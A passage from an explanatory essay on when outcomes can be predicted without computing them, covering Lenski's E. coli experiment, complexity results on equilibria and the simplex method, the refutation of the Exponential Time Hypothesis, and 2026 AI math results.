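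This landscape has only one peak and a population cannot get stuck on the way up, so the result is about which path evolution takes rather than where it ends. Weinreich and colleagues chose mutations they already knew worked well together, and assumed that bacteria faced only cefotaxime and didn't acquire genes from one another. *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* relaxed the analysis to allow neutral mutations, or two mutations at once. The number of possible paths rose as high as 4,800, but the chance that two runs would take the same path changed much less. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* also found that a few paths account for most outcomes when four positions in a protein vary. However, evolution can reach some good variants by gaining a mutation and later losing it.

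Fisher could predict a sex ratio without measuring any genotypes, while Weinreich and colleagues had to measure all 32. With 20 mutations, they would have had to measure more than a million.

### What similar bodies show

Distantly related species often evolve similar solutions, which biologists call convergent evolution. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes that focus light through a lens. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs separately evolved streamlined bodies. The paleontologist Simon Conway Morris takes such cases as evidence that evolution has few possible outcomes. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* recounts his comparison of evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean. Stephen Jay Gould, another paleontologist, held that chance matters so much that replaying the "tape of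 life" would never produce the same result.

Convergence is good evidence that physics limits the workable designs. Water resists a blunt body more than a tapered one, so an engineer who had never seen a fish could predict the rough shape of a fast swimmer. The details would be harder to predict. Sharks beat their tails from side to side, while dolphins beat theirs up and down because they descend from land mammals whose spines flexed that way. Vertebrate eyes have a blind spot because their nerve fibers run in front of the light-detecting cells and leave through a gap. Octopus eyes have the fibers behind these cells and no blind spot.

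A list of convergences also omits the lineages that faced similar conditions and evolved something else. Even true repetition may depend on a shared history. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) discusses sticklebacks, small fish that colonized Canadian lakes from the sea. In several lakes they split independently into a bottom-feeding form and an open-water form, while similar lakes nearby have only one form. The lakes with two forms appear to be those that the sea flooded a second time, bringing another wave of colonists. Blount concludes that repetition shows the power of selection over history only if the repeated outcome is the fittest one available.

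### Twelve populations and one new food

Richard Lenski began an experiment in 1988 that allows a more direct test. He founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one clone, so they were identical except for a harmless marker in half of them. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh medium, where it doubles between six and seven times. They also freeze samples every 500 generations, so they can revive ancestors and make them compete with their descendants.

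Much of the populations' evolution was repeatable. Blount reports that all twelve became fitter, quickly at first and then more slowly. They all evolved larger cells and lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose. At least three genes changed in every population, although the exact mutations within a gene usually differed.

The medium also contained about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, a leftover from a 1950 recipe. *E. coli* normally cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present. In January 2003, one of the populations turned cloudy. The researchers suspected contamination and restarted the population from a sample frozen at generation 33,000, but it turned cloudy again within three weeks. The bacteria had evolved to consume citrate, and the first weak citrate users had appeared shortly before generation 31,500.

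The mutation that let the bacteria use citrate might have taken 15 years to occur because it was rare, or because it depended on earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested this in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008) by restarting evolution from frozen samples. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones taken from the first 15,000 generations. Later clones produced them significantly more often, though still rarely. This suggests that the mutation depended on earlier ones, since the starting point should not have mattered if it were merely rare.

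Genome sequencing showed that the first step was an accidental duplication that put a silent citrate-transporter gene under a switch active in oxygen. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted this arrangement into strains from various dates and competed them against matching strains without it. It increased fitness by 2.4% in the genetic background where it had evolved and by about 1% in the original ancestor, close to the smallest difference such tests can detect. It was harmful in 11 of 23 other evolved strains, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20%. They concluded that early citrate users would have lost out to bacteria with better mutations for using glucose. Some of those mutations then made the citrate step harmful. It could succeed only after further mutations had restored its benefit and competition had slowed.

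Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute that history was decisive. When they grew another strain, K-12, with citrate as its only carbon source, citrate users evolved within 12 to 100 generations. Citrate users also appeared within two weeks in a medium with glucose when they transferred cultures weekly instead of daily. A gene that works in K-12 is broken in Lenski's strain, so Lenski's strain needs a second mutation to exploit citrate fully. Minnich and Hovde argue that the delay was long because the combination of the two mutations is rare.

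Their results show that the delay was specific to the strain and the daily schedule. They don't explain why later clones did better than the ancestor in the replay tests, and the founding strain's broken gene was itself a historical accident. Lenski's group had considered it possible that citrate use would evolve, since the unused citrate was there from the first day, but they couldn't predict from that which population would evolve it or when.

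### Forecasting evolution today

So far, biologists seem to have predicted evolution best when a trait has few dimensions and they know the trade-off that governs it. For example, a wasp's sex ratio is one number, and its effect on fitness follows from who mates with whom. Predictions are weaker when the fitness landscape has many peaks, or when a rare mutation opens a path to a new one.

Biologists have recently studied which aspects of evolution repeat. *Repeatability of evolution and genomic predictions of temperature adaptation in seed beetles* summarizes evidence that populations often evolve the same traits through different genes, depending on their history, although the genes tend to belong to the same molecular pathways. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* links how predictable the underlying molecular changes are to how complex the trait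 is. In *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) report another case in *E. coli* where the past restricts what can evolve next.

When no simple fitness argument is available, some researchers build detailed models. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes machine-learning methods that are beginning to generalize from measured protein variants to unmeasured ones. *Forecasting protein evolution by integrating birth-death population models* combines a model of how lineages branch and die out with a model of which changes a protein's structure can tolerate. This approach models much of the process that Fisher's argument could leave out, and it still requires selection strong enough to measure. If all the variants are equally fit, which ones spread depends on chance,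 and there is no optimum to predict.

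## When is there no shortcut to the answer?

Some outcomes, such as Fisher's sex ratio, can be predicted with a short argument, while others seem to take an enormous amount of work to predict. Computer scientists compare the difficulty of problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. They also distinguish four easily confused tasks: showing that an optimum or equilibrium exists, checking a proposed one, finding one, and predicting which one a particular process will reach.

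### Existence, checking and finding

Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities. A shortest trip must exist because the number of trips is finite, but there are about 6 × 10^16 of them. Anyone can measure a proposed trip, but Goldberg (2011) notes in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* that there is no obvious efficient way to check that it is the shortest. The single seller's answer was easier to check, because a line of algebra confirms the best price.

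In this field, a method is efficient if it takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, "Is there a round trip shorter than 1,000 km?" is in NP, because a short enough trip proves that the answer is yes.

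A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for everything else in the class. The yes-or-no version of the traveling salesman problem is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

Equilibria are different, because John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, provided that players may choose at random. An equilibrium is also easy to check by calculating the average payoff of each player's options against what the others are doing and seeing whether any player could do better by switching.

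Finding an equilibrium seems to be hard, but probably isn't NP-complete. Goldberg gives Nimrod Megiddo's argument for why it probably isn't. Suppose somebody could translate any logical formula into a game whose equilibria show whether the formula can be true. Then for every formula that can't be true, an equilibrium of its game would be a short proof that it can't. Complexity theorists think this is almost as unlikely as P = NP.

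### Any dead end, or the end of this corridor

Theorists use a different kind of problem to describe how hard equilibria are to find. In it, a building has 2^300 numbered rooms, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Each room has at most one door in and one door out, and a short program gives the neighbors of any room. Room 0 has a door out but no door in. Someone walking from room 0 can never return to an earlier room, because that room would need a door in that it doesn't have. The number of rooms is finite, so the walk must end at a room with no door out.

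PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce efficiently to finding a dead end other than room 0 in such a building. The building may contain other corridors, whose ends also count. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Goldberg acknowledges that this is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness. All PPAD problems would be easy if P = NP, and theorists know only a handful of PPAD-complete problems, compared with thousands of NP-complete ones.

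Now suppose the task is to find the end of the corridor that starts at room 0. Looking up a room's neighbors shows whether it is a dead end, but there is no obvious quick way to confirm that it lies on the right corridor. This version is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and theorists generally expect its hardest problems to be harder than any problem in NP.

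The Lemke–Howson algorithm, which finds equilibria of two-player games, follows a corridor of this kind. Its user picks one of the players' strategies, and each choice starts a path that ends at an equilibrium. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2018) proved in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that finding even one of the equilibria the algorithm could reach is PSPACE-complete. They placed two copies of a hard game inside a larger one, so that every starting choice leaves at least one copy undisturbed. The equilibrium in that copy encodes the end of the corridor from room 0. There is therefore no general shortcut to the algorithm's answer unless PSPACE problems turn out to be efficiently solvable.

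### Two equally good plans

The gap is even wider for linear programs, which maximize a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Suppose a workshop has 120 hours a week. A table takes 3 hours and earns $30, a chair takes 2 hours and earns $20, and the workshop can sell at most 30 of each. Both products earn $10 an hour, so any plan that uses all 120 hours earns the maximum of $1,200.

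The simplex method solves such problems by moving from one corner of the permitted region to a better one. Its inventor, George Dantzig, first proposed that each step increase the quantity that adds the most profit per unit. Under this rule, the workshop starts from nothing, adds tables until it reaches 30, then uses the remaining 30 hours for 15 chairs. But if the manager counts chairs in pairs, a pair earns $40, so the method adds chairs first and ends with 30 chairs and 20 tables. Someone who solved the problem another way would predict the profit correctly but could easily get the plan wrong.

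In this example, a forecaster can just follow the two steps. *The Complexity of the Simplex Method* (Fearnley and Savani, 2014) shows that finding the solution the simplex method reaches under Dantzig's rule is PSPACE-complete, even though linear programming is in P. No efficient method can therefore predict that solution in general, unless every PSPACE problem can be solved efficiently. In the paper's construction, the simplex method's steps drive a clock through nearly 2^n ticks, and at each tick a freely chosen circuit processes its own previous output. Predicting the final solution therefore requires the result of an exponentially long computation.

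This first result needs linear programs with several optimal solutions. If there is only one, the simplex method must end there, and any efficient algorithm for linear programming will find it. Fearnley and Savani also showed that predicting whether the method will ever choose to increase a particular quantity is PSPACE-complete, even when there is only one optimal solution, so the method's route can be hard to predict when its endpoint is easy to predict.

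The same thing happens in local search. PLS is the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve, where any available improvement is easy to find. One example is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that moving a single point to the other group cannot increase the total weight of the links between the groups.

| Problem | Finding any solution | Finding the one that a standard method reaches |
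|---|---|---|
| Linear program | in P | PSPACE-complete (simplex method, Dantzig's rule) |
| Dividing a network | PLS-complete | PSPACE-complete (local search from a given start) |
| Equilibrium of a two-player game | PPAD-complete | PSPACE-complete (Lemke–Howson) |

### Two hunters, three equilibria

Even when a game is small enough to solve by hand, the solution may not give a prediction. In the stag hunt, two hunters separately decide what to hunt. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. Goldberg uses these payoffs:

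| Payoff to a hunter | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 8 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 1 | 1 |

If both hunt stag, neither gains by switching, and the same is true if both hunt hare. In a third equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 1/8, which gives both options an average payoff of 1. All three satisfy the definition, but each hunter averages 8 in the first and 1 in the other two. Goldberg and colleagues call equilibrium concepts "nondeterministic predictions" for this reason, and admit that the phrase is an oxymoron.

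Choosing among equilibria requires an additional assumption. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed one based on the players' initial beliefs. Each player starts by responding to a guess about what the other will do, then gradually gives more weight to what the other is actually doing. If the hunters start by thinking that stag and hare are equally likely, hunting stag is worth 4 on average and hunting hare is worth 1, so both start with stag and stay with it. If a hare were worth 5, however, both would start with hare and stay with it, even though they would each get 8 by hunting stag together.

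This procedure gives a single answer for almost every game, but Goldberg and colleagues proved that computing it is PSPACE-complete, even for two players. Other ways of narrowing the choice can be hard too. For example, finding an equilibrium that guarantees a player a certain payoff is NP-complete.

A forecaster with records of past behavior may not need a theory of selection. If two hunters have gone after stag every week for a year, they will probably do so again. In many real coordination problems, such as which side of the road to drive on, people already follow a local convention. The forecaster then needs to know that convention, which can't be calculated from the payoffs.

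### Markets and evolution have to compute too

If an optimum is hard to compute, the process that is supposed to find it will also have difficulty. The computer scientist Kamal Jain remarked that if your laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market can't either. A market consists of people and machines with limited time, so if every method of finding the equilibrium prices would take centuries, traders won't reach them in an afternoon, and those prices would be a bad forecast. The students in Smith's experiments did reach the predicted price, but that price was easy to compute, since anyone who could see all the cards could have found it by counting.

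Artem Kaznatcheev made the corresponding argument about evolution in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019). He showed that finding a local peak of a fitness landscape is PLS-complete in a standard model of gene interactions, even if each gene's contribution to fitness depends on only two others. Unless all PLS problems can be solved quickly, on some landscapes no evolutionary process can reliably find even a local peak in a reasonable time, although biologists often assume that populations reach one fairly quickly. Some landscapes with a single peak are also slow to climb under standard models of selection, even though every step is uphill.

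On these hard landscapes, a population can keep improving for as long as anyone observes it. Kaznatcheev connects this to Lenski's bacteria, whose fitness is still rising at a slowing rate. This is suggestive, but Lenski's group has explained the same pattern by competition between helpful mutations and by diminishing returns. The theorems show that hard landscapes are possible but don't establish that real organisms face them. The small landscape that Weinreich and colleagues measured was easy.

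A predictor therefore needs to match the price that traders settled on or the trait that evolved, whether or not it is optimal. If the process ran for a limited number of steps, simulating it takes roughly the same number of steps. The PSPACE results above rely on methods that take exponentially many steps, so they do not apply to a workshop manager who stops after a thousand.

Sometimes there may be no shortcut, and nothing faster than simulating the process. For example, suppose we start with 2 and repeatedly square it, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9 and then 4 again. Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can work out in advance that the results repeat every four steps, so the result after 1,000,001 squarings is 4. But if the divisor has many hundreds of digits and nobody knows its factors, cryptographers assume that the only way to get the result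 is to do the squarings one after another.

*No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) reviews work that embeds long calculations like this one in PPAD problems. A predictor that can't run as many steps as the calculation needs would fail on these problems, unless it had the equivalent of the factors. How hard a process is to predict therefore depends on how much computation the process used, how much the predictor can use, and what the predictor already knows.

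### What worst-case results leave open

A completeness result means that no efficient algorithm handles every instance, assuming the class contains hard problems, but it does not show that the instances people meet in practice are hard. The simplex method is the best-known example of an algorithm whose worst case is much slower than its typical performance. It can take exponential time under Dantzig's rule, yet it generally works well in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation using "smoothed analysis." They showed that a version of the method takes polynomial time on average when small random errors disturb the numbers in a linear program.

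The results also describe how the computation needed grows with the size of the problem, so they don't imply much about small problems. An auction with two bidders is easy to solve even if auctions with thousands of different bidders are not. Structure can also make a problem easier, as the symmetry between bidders did in the first-price auction.

Accepting an approximate answer helps less than one might expect. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. An approximate equilibrium with error 0.1 is one where no player could gain more than 0.1 by switching strategies. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the best known polynomial-time method for two players guarantees an error of at most about 0.31. The known guarantees get worse as players are added and approach 1, a bound that any choice of strategies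 meets. Deng and colleagues proved that, if a conjecture about PPAD holds, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed error below 1 for every number of players.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

Many claims about exactly how long hard problems take used to depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. In the problem called 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition on a list. Each condition specifies a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has that value. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed number above zero.

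OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic released another refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI's algorithm runs in about 2^(c · n · log log n/√(log n)) time for some constant c. The factor multiplying n shrinks toward zero very slowly. With 2^100 variables and c = 1, the exponent would still be about 0.66n.

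The refutation doesn't help solve these problems in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same type would help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new approach will never beat existing solvers.

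Hardness results that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support, although their conclusions may still be true. One such result was that finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances among n people takes exponential time. Fortnow also points out that the algorithm does not speed up the traveling salesman problem, which still takes roughly 2^n steps for n cities, or about a million steps for 20 cities and 10^30 for 100.

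Many of the lost lower bounds may be recoverable in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to a 1990 hypothesis that the exponent cannot fall as low as n^0.99, or n to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis, and Brunner and colleagues proved that it implies many of the old lower bounds with slightly smaller exponents. For instance, ETH implied that the exponent for finding a round trip through all n junctions of a flat map grows at least as fast as √n. The 1990 hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49.

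P versus NP remains open. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both presented proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations with polynomials. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz) explains that this does not automatically settle P versus NP.

### Where PPAD stands now

The completeness results for PPAD, PLS and PSPACE do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they still hold after its refutation. Some finer estimates rely on a related conjecture, that finding a dead end in the building of corridors takes nearly exponential time. Deng and colleagues note that the new algorithms do not directly contradict this conjecture, because it already allowed for speedups that large. The refutation may still make people less confident in the conjecture, since the two hypotheses are similarly motivated.

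Other results from 2026 strengthen the case that equilibria are hard to find. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) explains that earlier lower bounds for approximate equilibria needed a second conjecture, known as "PCP for PPAD." OpenAI has now proved it, and the proof appears in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) as a "quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD." One consequence is that finding even a rough equilibrium is PPAD-hard in large networks where each player has two options and interacts with only three others. This remains true if a small share of the players are allowed to be far from their best choice.

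Cryptography provides a separate kind of evidence. Batziou and colleagues list more than a dozen constructions showing that PPAD is hard if various codes are secure, including one from 2026 based on a standard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several show that randomly generated instances are hard, not just the worst ones. They also apply to a narrower class that theorists designed for problems with a unique solution, so a problem can have only one answer and still be hard to solve. Still, cryptographers built these instances to be hard, and nothing suggests that ordinary markets resemble them.

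Batziou and colleagues extended this evidence to games in which a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others, as often happens when sellers of similar products compete on price. They proved that, unless certain cryptographic assumptions fail, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one without random choices, for all such games. Economists can still use Milgrom and Shannon's methods to predict the direction of change in these games, even when a market has too many products for anyone to calculate the prices. If every seller's costs rise and this makes higher prices more attractive to each of them, the highest and lowest equilibrium prices cannot fall.

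## Can anyone predict a new proof, design or exploit without finding it?

A few lines of algebra are enough to derive equilibrium bids and sex ratios from their objectives, but proofs are harder to predict. A proof is a list of steps that ends with the theorem, where each step follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier steps. A computer can quickly check a proposed list, but nobody knows a general method for producing one from the theorem with little computation. The same is true of an antenna that must cover a certain part of the sky, or an input that makes a program break its own security rules. Candidates are easy to test, but knowing the test gives us little idea of what a successful one looks like.

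### Short to describe, slow to work out

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it and then halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that fewer than one random string in 2^c can be shortened by c bits, so fewer than one in a million can be shortened by 20 bits.

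By this measure, even a very long proof can be simple. For any theorem that has a proof, a program can go through every string of symbols in order of length, run a proof checker on each, and print the first one that passes. Some proof checkers are only a few hundred lines long, so the program could fit on a few pages even if the proof would fill a book. But running it is hopeless, because with 100 different symbols there are 10^400 strings of just 200 symbols.

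In the 1980s, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which is roughly the running time of the shortest program that produces an object. Bennett also allowed programs slightly longer than the shortest, since an extra line of code can sometimes save an enormous amount of time. The million zeros are shallow. So are the coin tosses, because their shortest program more or less contains them and only has to print them. The first proof of a hard theorem may be very deep, but this is difficult to establish for any particular theorem because there could be a shortcut nobody has noticed.

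A compact characterization therefore has to be quick to use as well as short. The pricing formula (10 + c)/2 is both. "The first string that the checker accepts" is short, but finding that string could take longer than the age of the universe.

Finzi and colleagues define "time-bounded entropy" as, roughly, the number of bits of uncertainty that remain for the best predictor that must finish within a given time. It differs most from the usual measures on the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a generator turns 256 random bits into a million. The string has only 256 bits of uncertainty for somebody with unlimited time, who could try every seed, but nearly a million for a fast predictor. Finzi and colleagues prove that a fast predictor can learn almost nothing from the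 string. The proof assumes that these generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

### Five hundred bits for one prime

The same units measure how well a network predicts text. If it gives a probability of 1/2 to what comes next, its loss is 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. A probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes. If each prime has 512 binary digits, there are roughly 2^502 candidates, since about one in 355 numbers of that size is prime. A predictor that cannot factor the product can do little better than spread its probability across them, so its log loss on the first prime is about 500 bits. It can then find the second prime by division, so its loss there is almost zero.

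Whoever wrote the page chose two primes and multiplied them, so they didn't have to factor anything. If they had listed the primes before the product, a predictor would only have needed to multiply.

Partial information can also replace some of the work. In 1996, the mathematician Don Coppersmith published a fast way to recover a prime factor from the product and about the first half of the factor's digits. A predictor using this method would pay for the first half and then calculate the rest. The approximate costs in bits are:

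| What the predictor can do | First prime | Second prime |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor nor divide | 500 | 500 |
| Divide | 500 | 0 |
| Divide and use Coppersmith's method | 250 | 0 |
| Factor | 0 | 0 |

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, generated 100 million pairs of primes below 100,000 and trained a network the size of GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, to predict each pair from its product. The network's loss on the first prime was 12.1 bits, compared with about 13.0 bits if it had not seen the product. Its loss on the second prime, given the first, was 0.03 bits, so it had learned to divide almost perfectly but very little about factoring.

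These products are easy to factor, because an ordinary computer can try all 9,592 primes below 100,000 almost instantly. The 12.1 bits therefore reflect what a small network learned to do in one forward pass per digit. For a model that could write and run a program, the figure would be close to zero.

Primes of 512 bits are a much more serious obstacle. In September 2026, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis used Claude to help factor an 896-bit product. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that this took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, and produced no faster method. Multiplying two 512-bit primes gives a product of about 1,024 bits. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers have found a cheaper way to factor products of that size.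 Anyone who can't supply the 500 bits therefore lacks a good enough method or enough computing power, and nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible.

### What can be forecast without the answer

You can know that a number has factors without knowing any of them. For example, dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 91 must have factors, but the calculation doesn't reveal that they are 7 and 13. Tests of this kind are fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

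General features can also be easier to predict than details. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer who lacks the time to run the rules exactly can still learn what kinds of moving patterns emerge and how they interact.

The Navier–Stokes problem is a mathematical example. The question is whether the standard equations for fluids can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time, even when the motion starts smoothly. The fluid's energy has to stay finite, so anyone could infer that the fastest region would have to shrink as it sped up. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a solution in which this happens, a vortex that spirals inward while stretching. But the inference isn't enough to construct the vortex, or to show that any breakdown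 is possible.

Forecasters can also predict when problems will be solved. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted in 2025 that AI would sweep through the literature within a few years and solve thousands of conjectures, including some famous ones. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its agents. Without having any of the proofs, Tao had correctly predicted that AI would solve open problems in large numbers, though not yet by the thousands.

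A success rate of about 9% would help estimate how many problems the same model would solve in a similar batch. Predicting which problems it would solve is harder, partly because OpenAI has not released data on the ones its agents failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

Intuition can mislead people about what kinds of results to expect. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results from the summer of 2026, describes only one as a disproof. Four others are new bounds, including one on how densely spheres can fill space in many dimensions. Someone who thought AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples would have expected mostly disproofs. But OpenAI chose the results, so the mix may not be typical.

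People can even put odds on a discovery without making it themselves. In late November 2026, a rumor spread that an AI lab had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption that depends on the difficulty of factoring a 617-digit number. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of this happening by the end of the year at 3%, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026).

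### Bent wire, 48 multiplications and software flaws

NASA engineers used an evolutionary program to design an antenna for three small satellites launched in 2006. The program generated shapes of bent wire, simulated how well each would transmit, and made new shapes by altering and combining the best ones. The result looks like a mangled paperclip. When a change of orbit required the antenna to cover a different part of the sky, the engineers reran the search and had a new design in about a month. An expert could have estimated the antenna's size from the radio signal's wavelength, and the mission's requirements set its minimum performance, but nobody had a formula for the bends.

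AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a similar loop to improve computer programs, except that language models propose the changes. One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 it takes to apply a method from 1969 twice.

Guessing that 48 multiplications would be enough would not have been difficult, but it would have brought a forecaster almost no closer to the method itself. Each of the 48 multiplies a weighted sum of the 16 entries in one grid by a weighted sum of the 16 in the other, and 16 more weights determine where the result goes. That makes 2,304 weights, which must satisfy 4,096 equations. A computer can check a given set of weights in moments, but even if each weight could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^1099 sets to consider.

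Software exploits, inputs that make a program do something its security rules forbid, are also predictable only in aggregate. Large, old programs nearly always contain flaws, and many flaws are familiar kinds of mistakes. The Straits Times lists the recent discovery of serious flaws in PHP, a common programming language, among several cases where AI has exposed weaknesses in widely used software. In any year of PHP's existence, it would have been safe to predict that it had undiscovered flaws. That prediction could have justified hiring more people to look for them, but it would not have identified which line to fix.

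### How hints make a proof cheaper

A predictor usually sees more than the theorem before it reaches the proof. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and at each step a thousand continuations look equally plausible. A predictor that gives them equal probability has a loss of about 10 bits per step, or 100 in total. If the paper begins with an outline that narrows each step to eight options, the loss falls to 3 bits per step, or 30 in total.

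The predictor also has an advantage over the mathematician who discovered the proof, because the predictor sees each correct step in the text before having to predict the next one. A mathematician who could test only complete proofs would face 10^30 combinations, while one who could check each step separately would have to test at most 10,000 options. Mathematicians are usually somewhere between these extremes, since they can prove some intermediate results separately but can't always tell whether those results will be useful.

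OpenAI's agents had several hints while working on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The rumor suggested that the problems were within reach. Staff gave some groups of agents the versions that required a proof and others the versions that required a disproof, so no group had to decide which to attempt. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, showed them the Euler solution, and later passed the most useful ideas between groups. The agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 88 hours after the first of them started.

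Once a technique is public, it can help people find related results quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open since 1946. A week later, people had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. OpenAI lists five later papers that the disproof inspired, including one on how hard it is to find the two points in a set that are farthest apart.

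Outside knowledge can make even a concealed text easy to predict. Yudkowsky's other example is a page that lists a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, followed by the text that produced it. Nobody knows a practical way to work backward from a good hash to its text, but anyone can check a guess. During the RSA rumor, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted the hash of an unpublished paper's title as proof of having seen the paper. Freedom Bunker reports that less than an hour later, Michael Debono posted a title that matched. It isn't clear how Debono knew the title, but trying random strings of letters would not have worked.

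Finding one proof of a theorem doesn't guarantee predicting the proof on the page, because a theorem can have many. The mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also solved a version of the Euler problem that allows an outside force. Scientific American quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI as saying that the company's model used totally different means. A network that could solve such problems would still need hints from the text to tell which approach the author had taken.

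### How much did the 2026 systems search?

The agents that solved Navier–Stokes searched a great deal by human standards. About 10,000 of them worked at once and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. The programmer Simon Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at public prices. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that.

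This search was tiny, though, compared with the number of possible proofs. 130 billion tokens is about 2^37, so even if every token had been a complete guess, blind guessing would probably have failed on anything with more than about 37 bits of uncertainty. It would be useless for finding a 512-bit prime, where a near miss gives no clue to the answer. The agents must have narrowed the possibilities mostly through what the model had learned, the papers they could look up, and feedback from partial results.

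Many other solutions took much less effort. OpenAI's ten results from the summer cost roughly $2,000 in tokens in total. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the October release mostly used a single prompt per problem and an average of about three hours of computing per solution. These averages understate the effort per solution because they leave out the problems the system failed to solve. If the failures in October also took three hours each, the average rises to about 32 hours per solution, which is still very little for problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

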